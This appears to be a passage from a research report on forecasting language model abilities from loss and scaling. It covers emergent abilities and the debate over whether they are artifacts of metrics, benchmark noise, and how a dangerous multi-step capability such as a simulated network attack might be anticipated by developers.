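A model's loss might determine its abilities even if nobody can forecast them. Even if all models with a loss of 2.0 solved the same problems, a developer whose best model had a loss of 2.2 might not know which problems those would be.

There is good evidence for a limited version of this correspondence. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models saved during training, to see how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers to test questions. The paper varied one aspect of model design or training at a time. Model size, the length of text a model could take in at once, and training settings made almost no difference to the relationship. The method of splitting text into tokens and the design of the network had a small effect, while changing the training data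 had a substantial one.

For example, they trained two models of about 420 million parameters on C4, one with the Llama design and the other with the Mamba design, which processes text very differently. Their average losses on the test answers were 4.78 and 4.75. A second Llama model, trained on a collection of educational web pages, had the same average loss on general text as the first, 3.58. But its loss on the test answers was only 4.04, because it had learned more of what the tests covered.

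This is consistent with what Schaeffer's team found. Loss on the correct answers is calculated in step 1 of the multiple-choice calculation, before the wrong options are considered, and both teams found that step 1 behaves regularly. In the study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve as closely as on other tests. That loss would have shown steady progress towards an ability the model did not yet have, but not when the model would gain it.

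There is some evidence that the correspondence extends to accuracy. In the 2026 experiments with very small models described earlier, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for two network designs trained on the same data. On several tasks easy enough for such models, all the points for both designs fell on the same trend. But the researchers recommend using the correspondence to improve a model on fixed data, not to predict what the model will be able to do.

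Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. With the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. They argue that the average loss is too crude because it treats every token alike. If one model predicts ordinary prose slightly better than another, and the steps of a calculation slightly worse, the two may have the same average loss but won't be equally good at mathematics. They instead learn a weight for each token from the test results of existing models, so that the tokens that matter for a given ability count for more.

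The mismatch is larger among models that differ in both data and post-training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text. The correlation with their rankings on six hard benchmarks averaged only 0.36. The team then fed expert solutions through each model and recorded, among other things, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top guesses. A combination of such measures, tuned on other benchmarks, raised the correlation to 0.81. Ranking existing models is easier than forecasting a new one's performance, but the result suggests that loss predicts benchmark performance poorly partly because of the text on which researchers measure it.

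Forecasters can also predict task performance without using loss. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) predicted average scores directly from training compute and prompt length, with a formula fitted to versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, the forecasts for arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation were all within about three points of the actual scores. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the forecast for common-sense reasoning was 26 points too low. Again, the method worked best for a larger model from the same family.

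### Choosing tests that are easier to forecast

Part of the remaining error comes from the tests. Heineman and colleagues define two properties of a benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / their average

The signal measures how well the benchmark separates better models from worse ones trained with similar amounts of compute. The noise measures how much the score varies from one checkpoint to the next, when the model has barely changed. Suppose a group of models score between 40 and 50 per cent, with an average of 45, while one model's final checkpoints vary around 45 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The signal is about 0.22 (10/45), the noise is 0.02 (0.9/45), and the ratio is about 11.

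Across 30 benchmarks, noise accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in how far forecasts missed a 13-billion-parameter model's score. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in the accuracy of simpler predictions about whether the better of two small models would still be better after scaling up.

Removing questions can therefore improve a test. A selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full set and gave slightly more reliable comparisons between models. Some of the noise may come from mistakes in the questions. Other researchers had found 20 subjects in which at least 5 per cent of the questions contained errors, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

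Replacing the score brought a bigger gain. The team measured a model's loss on the reference solution, divided by the solution's length, instead of checking whether the model solved the problem. When they used models with at most 1 billion parameters to forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's score, the typical error fell from 38.6 to 5.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 23.6 to 1.0 per cent on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Forecasts improved on 73 per cent of the benchmarks but became much worse on a few. On SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, the error grew from 7.6 to 27.8 per cent.

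Even with improved forecasts of how much probability the next model will give to a reference solution, however, a developer still doesn't know how often the model will solve the problem by itself. That success rate is what matters for dangerous tasks such as breaking into a server.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* keeps the original score and instead makes the problems easier with graded hints. In one version, a stronger model that has seen the worked solution helps to choose each token, and the researchers can adjust its influence. More help improves performance much as more scale does, so weak models with a lot of help show the part of the curve that stronger models will later reach alone. One experiment forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations, which solved 25.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A standard scaling law gave a forecast 13 percentage points too low when fitted to models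 with at most 10²⁰ operations, and 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10²². With hints, a forecast from the weakest group of models came within three points.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a breakthrough curve can be predicted. But the researchers already had the result they were predicting, and such hints require a correct solution, which may not exist for a task that no one has yet managed. They also excluded from their main comparison any case in which every model in the family scored zero without help, so it is hard to judge how often the method would predict an ability that then fails to appear.

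### Small models and hard tasks

None of these forecasts targeted a current frontier model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest model that Gadre's team trained used less than a fiftieth of the compute of GPT-3, a 2020 model. Lourie, Hu and Cho used the same models, plus others with at most 1 billion parameters. Most of the evidence that models with the same loss have the same ability comes from models of about 400 million parameters, with a few of up to 7 billion. Heineman's 13-billion-parameter target used slightly more compute than GPT-3. Gadre's team also left post-training to future work.

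Larger models may be more predictable on these tests. Weak models score close to chance on many of them, where a small shift between options can decide the score. As with BoolQ, some trends appear only once the models cover a wide enough range of ability.

But a model is weak or strong only relative to a task. If today's best models almost never succeed at some dangerous task, they are in the same position as a tiny model on a hard exam, however much compute went into training them. The developer will also have fewer models to work with than these researchers did, since few companies train dozens of large models on identical data just to fit a curve.

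## Emergent abilities and the reply that they are artifacts of measurement

Researchers were already disputing breakthrough curves before most of this forecasting work began. In 2022, researchers mainly at Anthropic and Google argued that language models gain some abilities abruptly, at a scale nobody could have predicted. A year later, three researchers at Stanford replied that the abruptness often came from how others had scored the models' answers. If they are right, a developer may be able to anticipate a dangerous ability by measuring something other than outright success in its weaker models.

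### The claim of 2022

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described a pattern they found paradoxical. As models grow, their loss falls predictably and their average performance over many tasks tends to improve with it, yet performance on a particular task can stay near zero and then rise abruptly. They compared this with the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

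Ganguli and colleagues gave addition as their first example. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added two three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 8 per cent for the model with 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent for the one with 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 per cent, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might also appear only in large models and be difficult to anticipate.

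Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An ability is emergent, in their sense, when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of performance against scale, such an ability stays close to chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it directly. They collected dozens of examples from earlier research, including these:

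| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Doing better on mathematical word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

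The word-meaning test shows how a lack of improvement as models grow can mislead. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a Google model with the same general design and about eight times the training compute, later succeeded.

The threshold for an ability can also differ between models. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A developer that improves its data may therefore reach an ability sooner than we would predict from a graph of older models.

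The claim is that scores rise sharply, from nothing to good over a small range of scale, and unpredictably, in that nobody could have said beforehand where the rise would come. CSET points out that the one-sentence definition includes neither sharpness nor unpredictability. Read literally, it would also cover abilities that develop gradually, such as the skills that professional basketball players have but lacked at age five. Unpredictability is the greater worry for a developer, who could prepare for a steep rise if they knew where it would begin.

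### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that both sharpness and unpredictability could result from the choice of metric, meaning the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Their argument has five steps:

1. Within a family of models, the loss per token falls smoothly as the models grow, in line with scaling laws.
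2. The probability of getting a single token right therefore rises smoothly too.
3. Researchers often use a metric that converts this probability into a score in a steep or all-or-nothing way. Under exact match, for example, an answer scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise.
4. A test with few questions can't measure very low scores, so the smaller models appear to have no ability at all.
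5. Researchers have tested few large models, so a wide gap often separates the last failure from the first success.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an answer has T tokens and the model's average loss on each is ℓ. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−ℓ). If errors on different tokens are independent,

exact-match rate ≈ p^T = e^(−Tℓ)

average number of wrong tokens ≈ T(1 − p)

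The number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line as p rises, but the exact-match rate stays low and then climbs steeply, especially for long answers. The table gives the results for four models of increasing size and a ten-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match rate | Chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% | 74% |
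| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% | practically 0 |

Each model makes one fewer mistake than the one before, but the exact-match rate rises by 2, then 8, then 24 percentage points. The smallest model solves about one problem in 165, so it would usually score zero on a 50-question test. A test would need about 500 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one that the model answers correctly. Someone who used only 50 questions could easily conclude that the smallest model lacks the ability and that the ability first appears around the third model.

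Multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, though the wrong options complicate it in ways that Schaeffer's later study described. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but find that treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They wrote that exact match may disguise "compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved even among models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was an incomplete explanation at best, because many of their examples were classification tasks, where the model doesn't need to get a long string of tokens right. They also noted that they couldn't use the improving loss to predict where the scores would start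 to rise.

### Three tests of the explanation

The Stanford team first tested its explanation on four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. It gave them two worked examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The team then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, and found that performance improved smoothly. When the team generated enough additional questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match, and scores fell with the length of the answer roughly in line with p^T.

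In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not convinced that emergent abilities are artifacts of measurement. Some of their objections are reasonable. A few of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular, and the Stanford team offered no statistical test of how well its formula fitted. Four models are also very few for judging whether a curve is smooth, particularly when the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

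Their objection to edit distance is weaker. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, although the answer is off by 7,000. The size of the error matters to someone who wants to use the answer. But counting the digits a model already gets right is a sensible way to forecast when it will get them all right.

Berti and colleagues also object that the graphs with more test data use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look gradual. They are right that this is still a large jump. But the logarithmic axis also lets readers see that the weaker models had some ability, which weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, though not the claim that they appear sharply.

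For the second test, the Stanford team turned to published results on BIG-Bench. If emergence belonged to the ability itself, it should appear under any reasonable metric. The team measured it with a score from the BIG-Bench project:

emergence score = (highest performance − lowest performance) / (median change from one model to the next)

A family of four models that improved in equal steps would get 3 on this measure of emergence. A family that scored 25.0, 25.1, 25.3 and 60 per cent would get 175, because two of its three changes are tiny. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence by this measure.

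That count depends on the cut-off, which Berti and colleagues report was a score above 100. Four successive models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent on a task would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. But the team got a similar result from a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Only 4 of the 39 metrics appeared on that list, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

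This percentage would be more informative alongside the number of tasks that used each metric, since a very common metric might top the list anyway. The team also made a direct comparison that avoids this problem. It took tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the smoother Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The team also warned that a few jumps might appear by chance, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations to search.

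In the third test, the team tried to make abilities seem to appear abruptly in image models, where it knew of no reported cases. One set of small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team counted the share of photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Something similar happened with networks that classify handwritten characters when they got credit only for classifying a whole series correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create the appearance of a jump, but they don't establish which jumps in language models arose that way.

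Schaeffer and colleagues think that some reported emergent abilities are mirages. They allow that others may be genuine, and do not claim that language models "cannot display emergent abilities". An earlier version of their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". They softened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the published version.

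Others interpreted the result more strongly. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI suggested that it might end the worry about unpredictable abilities. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had debunked the 2022 paper.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already tested in 2022 whether the jump depended on the choice of metric. For three tasks in which the model writes out an answer, they used every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared under all of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can also exaggerate small changes. Both compare the wording of an answer with a reference text. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a common version of ROUGE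 dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5 to 10 per cent. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because the answer contains no run of four words to match.

One BIG-Bench task, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, is harder to explain as an artifact of measurement. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei points out that even the loss on this task has a large kink that breaks the trend. Premise 1 of the Stanford argument, that loss falls smoothly, is therefore false for this task.

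Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Du and colleagues of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the jumps remained when the researchers switched to the Brier score or to the probability of the correct option. The Brier score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, so the effect of changing the metric can vary by task and model.

There is also evidence from individual training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten runs with different random starting values at each size. They tracked the probability of the correct next token on simple tasks, such as repeating a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. This probability should change smoothly if emergence is an artifact of the metric,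 but it stayed very small for much of the run and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing differed between runs of the same size, though larger models acquired the ability earlier on average.

These models are tiny, and a jump within a training run isn't the same as a jump from one model size to the next. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would also count as "very small", so some gradual progress may have come before the visible jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless cites several other studies with similar results and concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

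Berti and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. But their curves combine models from many families, which can hide jumps, as averaging over many tasks can.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Anthropic, praised the Stanford paper for separating the components of multistep tasks but added, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." This seems right, since nobody has a good estimate of what share of the reported jumps are genuine. The well-documented ones come from small models or from benchmarks unrelated to danger.

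### Which measure matters for harm

Finding a smoother metric that removes every jump would not show which metric describes the danger. Wei illustrates this with the sum 15 + 23. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but the user wants 38, and partial credit for anything else is weak evidence that the model can add. CSET agrees that a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that can't do it at all.

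Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps gradually get higher, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. As an invented example, suppose the jump heights have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The athlete clears the hurdle 2 per cent of the time when the average jump is 90 centimetres, 50 per cent at 100 centimetres, and 98 per cent at 110 centimetres. Someone who records only whether the athlete clears the hurdle will see almost no progress for months, followed by a sudden improvement.

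Barak doesn't conclude that emergence is merely a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require the model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can make all the later steps wrong. On such tasks, the steep curve accurately describes what the model can achieve.

A cyberattack can depend on a long chain of steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and finally take data from a protected database. Suppose that every step must succeed and that the steps are independent and equally hard. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time would complete the attack 3.4 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it would complete the attack 19 per cent of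 the time, and at 98 per cent, 52 per cent. A gain of eight percentage points on the smooth measure, success per step, would therefore take the model from rarely completing the attack to completing it more often than not.

Attackers may not need a reliable model. If they can retry easily and their failures go unnoticed, a model that completes 3.4 per cent of its attacks has an even chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The evaluation of The Last Ones used five independent runs, in which such a model would have an 84 per cent chance of completing no attacks. The problem of small tests, which the Stanford team raised about arithmetic, is therefore more serious here, because a developer could record a score of zero for a model that is already useful to a patient attacker.

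All-or-nothing scores can also miss harm. An intruder who steals passwords but never reaches the database has already done damage, and a skilled criminal may need a model's help with only one step. In these cases, success at individual steps is the better measure, and the danger may grow more gradually than the rate of complete attacks. A developer has to work out how the harm would happen before choosing a metric, and may need both kinds for some threats.

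### Using a smooth measure to make a forecast

A defender of the Stanford view can accept that the steep metric is the one that matters, because it describes the harm, and still use a smooth metric to help predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or a very large number of test questions if a developer prefers exact-match scoring.

Suppose that ten times more compute halves the loss per token, and that two existing models have losses of 0.8 and 0.4. On ten-token answers, their exact-match rates are 0.03 and 1.8 per cent, so both would look nearly incapable on a test of ordinary length. But a developer that had measured the losses could predict the steep rise that follows. It would expect the next model to have a loss of 0.2 and an exact-match rate of 13.5 per cent, and the one after that to have a loss of 0.1 and a rate of 37 per cent.

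Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very significant if it could predict a more important score, but when he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. There is now some evidence. OpenAI used the same idea to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on coding problems, giving small models many attempts at each problem to measure low success rates. Patel and colleagues also point to PassUntil, a method that samples answers until one is correct. It can measure extremely low success rates and has made the chance of solving a given task predictable from small models.

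Despite these successes, the Stanford paper itself didn't forecast the jumps, because it applied its smoother metrics after they had been observed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

Converting a smooth measure into a steep one also magnifies forecasting errors. If a developer forecasts that its next model will succeed at 95 per cent of steps, and the true figure is 97 per cent, the forecast for single steps is two percentage points too low. For a chain of 32 steps, the developer would expect a success rate of 19 per cent and get 38 per cent.

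The conversion may not follow the simple formula at all. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumption of independent steps. They calculate the number of steps that a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of making no mistake:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H is 69 steps when p is 99 per cent and 693 steps when p is 99.9 per cent. The researchers then tested models on the very simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. They supplied both the list and the plan, so the models needed no special knowledge.

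Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps than the smaller ones. Even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 steps. Accuracy declined during the task partly because models made more mistakes when their input already contained their own errors. A developer that had measured only the first step would have found almost no difference between most of these models and would have overestimated how long they could stay accurate.

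Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. When Sinha and colleagues asked for several steps at once, DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, could carry out more than 100. If a developer had used models that answered directly to fit a formula for predicting performance on chains of steps from performance on single steps, the formula would have been badly wrong for reasoning models.

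*h1* (2025) gives another example of the gap between success on single steps and success on chains of them. A model solved about 83 per cent of single school mathematics problems. If success depended only on the individual steps, it should have solved about 47 per cent of chains of four. It solved 6.7 per cent of them before it was trained on chains of three, and 15.6 per cent afterwards. A forecast based on single problems would not have captured this improvement.

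A more basic difficulty, according to Barak, is that forecasting success at a complicated task requires breaking it into simpler parts whose improvement can be predicted, and often nobody knows how to do that until somebody has solved the task. The coach in his comparison can measure the height of each jump and knows the height of the hurdle, but a developer may know neither. Barak concludes that even with a precise forecast of a model's loss, we may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model with a tenth of the compute can already do. A developer also can't measure progress towards an ability it hasn't thought of, and Ganguli and colleagues note that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until a user happens to ask for them.

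For known dangers, partial measures are sometimes available in advance. The Last Ones groups the 32 steps of an attack into nine milestones and scores each model by how many it reaches. A developer can record progress well before any model completes the attack, using a measure chosen before the results were known. The measure might still mislead if one step is much harder than the rest. Successive models could get steadily further and then all stop at the same milestone, and their earlier progress would give little idea of when one would get past it.

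## How real jumps could arise, and attempts to see them early

If some abilities do arrive abruptly, the cause matters to developers because only some causes would leave traces in weaker models. Researchers proposed most of the explanations between 2022 and 2024. The most important finding since then is probably that a jump can depend partly on chance.

### Many small jumps behind a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how loss can fall smoothly while single abilities appear suddenly. They make three assumptions:

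1. Knowledge comes in separate units, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a number sequence. A network has either learned a unit or it hasn't.
2. Some units reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. Usefulness follows a power law. The k-th unit helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

If every unit lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network that has learned the first n units has a reducible loss proportional to n^−α. If every unit also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, which gives the familiar scaling law. The network learns each unit suddenly, but each one affects so little text that the average loss barely changes.

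Michaud and colleagues first tested this on 500 artificial puzzles, some far more common than others. In each puzzle, a network had to predict whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. As the networks grew, the average loss followed a power law, but the loss on each puzzle fell abruptly at roughly one network size, which was generally smaller for more common puzzles. So the mechanism can work, at least on data designed to suit it.

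The results on real text were less clear-cut. In a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. If the theory is right, most predictions draw on several units. Michaud and colleagues admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run at each size.

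Later theoretical work has kept parts of the idea. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in the units' usefulness from the structure of the data instead of assuming it, but suggests that networks learn the units gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original theory predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

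The theory suggests a way to forecast an ability from how often it would help predict the training text. With the exponent that Michaud's team measured, α = 0.083, a skill that helps one-tenth as often comes 10^(1/1.083), or about 8.4, times later in the order and needs a model about 8.4 times larger. It is much less clear how to count the tokens that hacking skill helps predict.

### Tasks that need several skills

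A task can draw on units from different places in this order. If the units are widely spread and each improves performance a little, the score rises gradually. If the task needs all of them at once, the model fails until it has the last one. Suppose an attack needs the units ranked 50, 400 and 9,000. A model with the first 8,000 units has two of the three but never succeeds.

The steps of a task may also improve gradually, as in the 32-step cyberattack discussed earlier. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, worked out what follows if the pass rate on every step obeys

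pass rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for that step. They proved that success on the whole chain then grows more slowly than this law would predict from the smaller models, because the hardest step increasingly holds it back. The curve can still look steep on an ordinary graph, but it doesn't outrun the forecast.

Where performance improves faster than the simple law predicts, Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several circuits for the same task, each a group of parameters that carries out a particular calculation. One circuit contributes most to performance in small models but improves slowly as models grow. Another starts out worse but improves faster and contributes most in large models, so a forecast based on small models describes the wrong circuit. This explanation fitted their data better than the simple law did,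 but they call their test superficial because they did not look for the circuits themselves.

### Scaling curves with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe the shape of such curves without committing themselves to a cause. Their formula joins several power laws together. With one join, or break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

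Here y might be the error rate and x the training compute. The break comes at x = d, c₀ sets the slope before it, and c₁ is the change in slope. A small f makes the break sharp. The table shows an invented test with four answer options per question, so guessing gives an error rate of 75 per cent. It uses a = 0, b = 0.75, c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 0.3.

| Compute, as a multiple of d | Error with a sharp break (f = 0.1) | Error with a gradual break (f = 1) |
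|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 72.9% |
| 1 | 73.5% | 60.9% |
| 10 | 37.6% | 36.5% |
| 100 | 18.8% | 18.8% |

The two curves end at the same point, but only the gradual one can be detected early. At a tenth of the compute, its error is already two points below chance, a difference that a long test could pick up. Scores from before a sharp break provide almost no information about where the break will occur.

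This formula extrapolated best on 69 per cent of image-recognition tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks in a comparison with four others. Caballero and colleagues note that, with enough breaks, it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit does not explain anything by itself. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) adds that most methods in this field produce a single best estimate. A developer who fears a break also needs to know the range of plausible curves.

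### Sudden improvement late in training

A jump can also come late in a single training run. Researchers call this grokking, and Power and colleagues first described it in small networks that learned clock-style arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises how the networks first memorised the training problems while doing no better than chance on new ones, then suddenly solved the new ones too after many more passes through the same data.

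One explanation, which Hu and colleagues take from earlier work, is that such a network develops one circuit that memorises and another that applies the general rule, and that the general one eventually becomes more efficient. Hong and Hong describe research in which useful structure built up inside the network while its test accuracy stayed flat, so someone who knew what structure to look for could have anticipated the jump.

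Language models rarely see the same text often enough to memorise all of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model might still have fitted one pattern, such as addition, while it is far from fitting the rest. If so, a checkpoint from midway through training could lack an ability that the finished model has, even though both have the same size and training data.

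### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. Scores on eight of these improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. A small model trained for long enough began to improve at the same loss as a large one.

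The jumps on the two exams remained when Du and colleagues switched to smoother metrics. The Brier score, on which lower is better, makes this more convincing. Before the threshold it improved only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent, since (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right ones.

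If developers knew such thresholds in advance, they could use an accurate loss forecast to predict when an ability would appear. But nothing in the results of models with a loss above 2.2 indicated where the threshold lay. The 2.2 figure also applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that larger models may have no further thresholds.

### Jumps that depend on chance

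Nearly all of this evidence comes from one training run per setting. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small networks at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

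In a hypothetical example of how this affects a scaling curve, a developer trains ten models at each of three sizes. Each model scores 90 per cent if it has the ability and zero if it doesn't.

| Size | Runs with the ability | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 of 10 | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 5 of 10 | 45% | 0% and 90% equally |
| Large | 9 of 10 | 81% | 90% |

The average rises by 36 points at each step. Now suppose the developer can do only one run per size, with the same chances of success. The developer has an 81 per cent chance of seeing one clean jump from 0 to 90, which is equally likely to come at the medium size or the large one. There is a 10 per cent chance that the ability will seem to disappear at a larger size. In the remaining 9 per cent of cases, all three models have the ability or none does.

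Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their real networks. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any one token of the answer. So the jump in a single run can be real even if the ability doesn't appear at a fixed size.

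One change was abrupt. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, but a group of successful runs appeared at three layers. This happened well before most runs succeeded, so training many small models could reveal an ability early. In the example, a developer would need 29 small runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

Training a full language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team took two existing ones, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It reset their last layers at random 80 times and continued training on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups on MMLU, while the larger model's runs all reached about chance level or better. The smaller model's loss on the exam answers also split, but its overall training loss did not. This suggests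 that two models with nearly the same overall loss can differ in a particular ability. Du's team, with one run per setting, would have been unlikely to notice such a difference.

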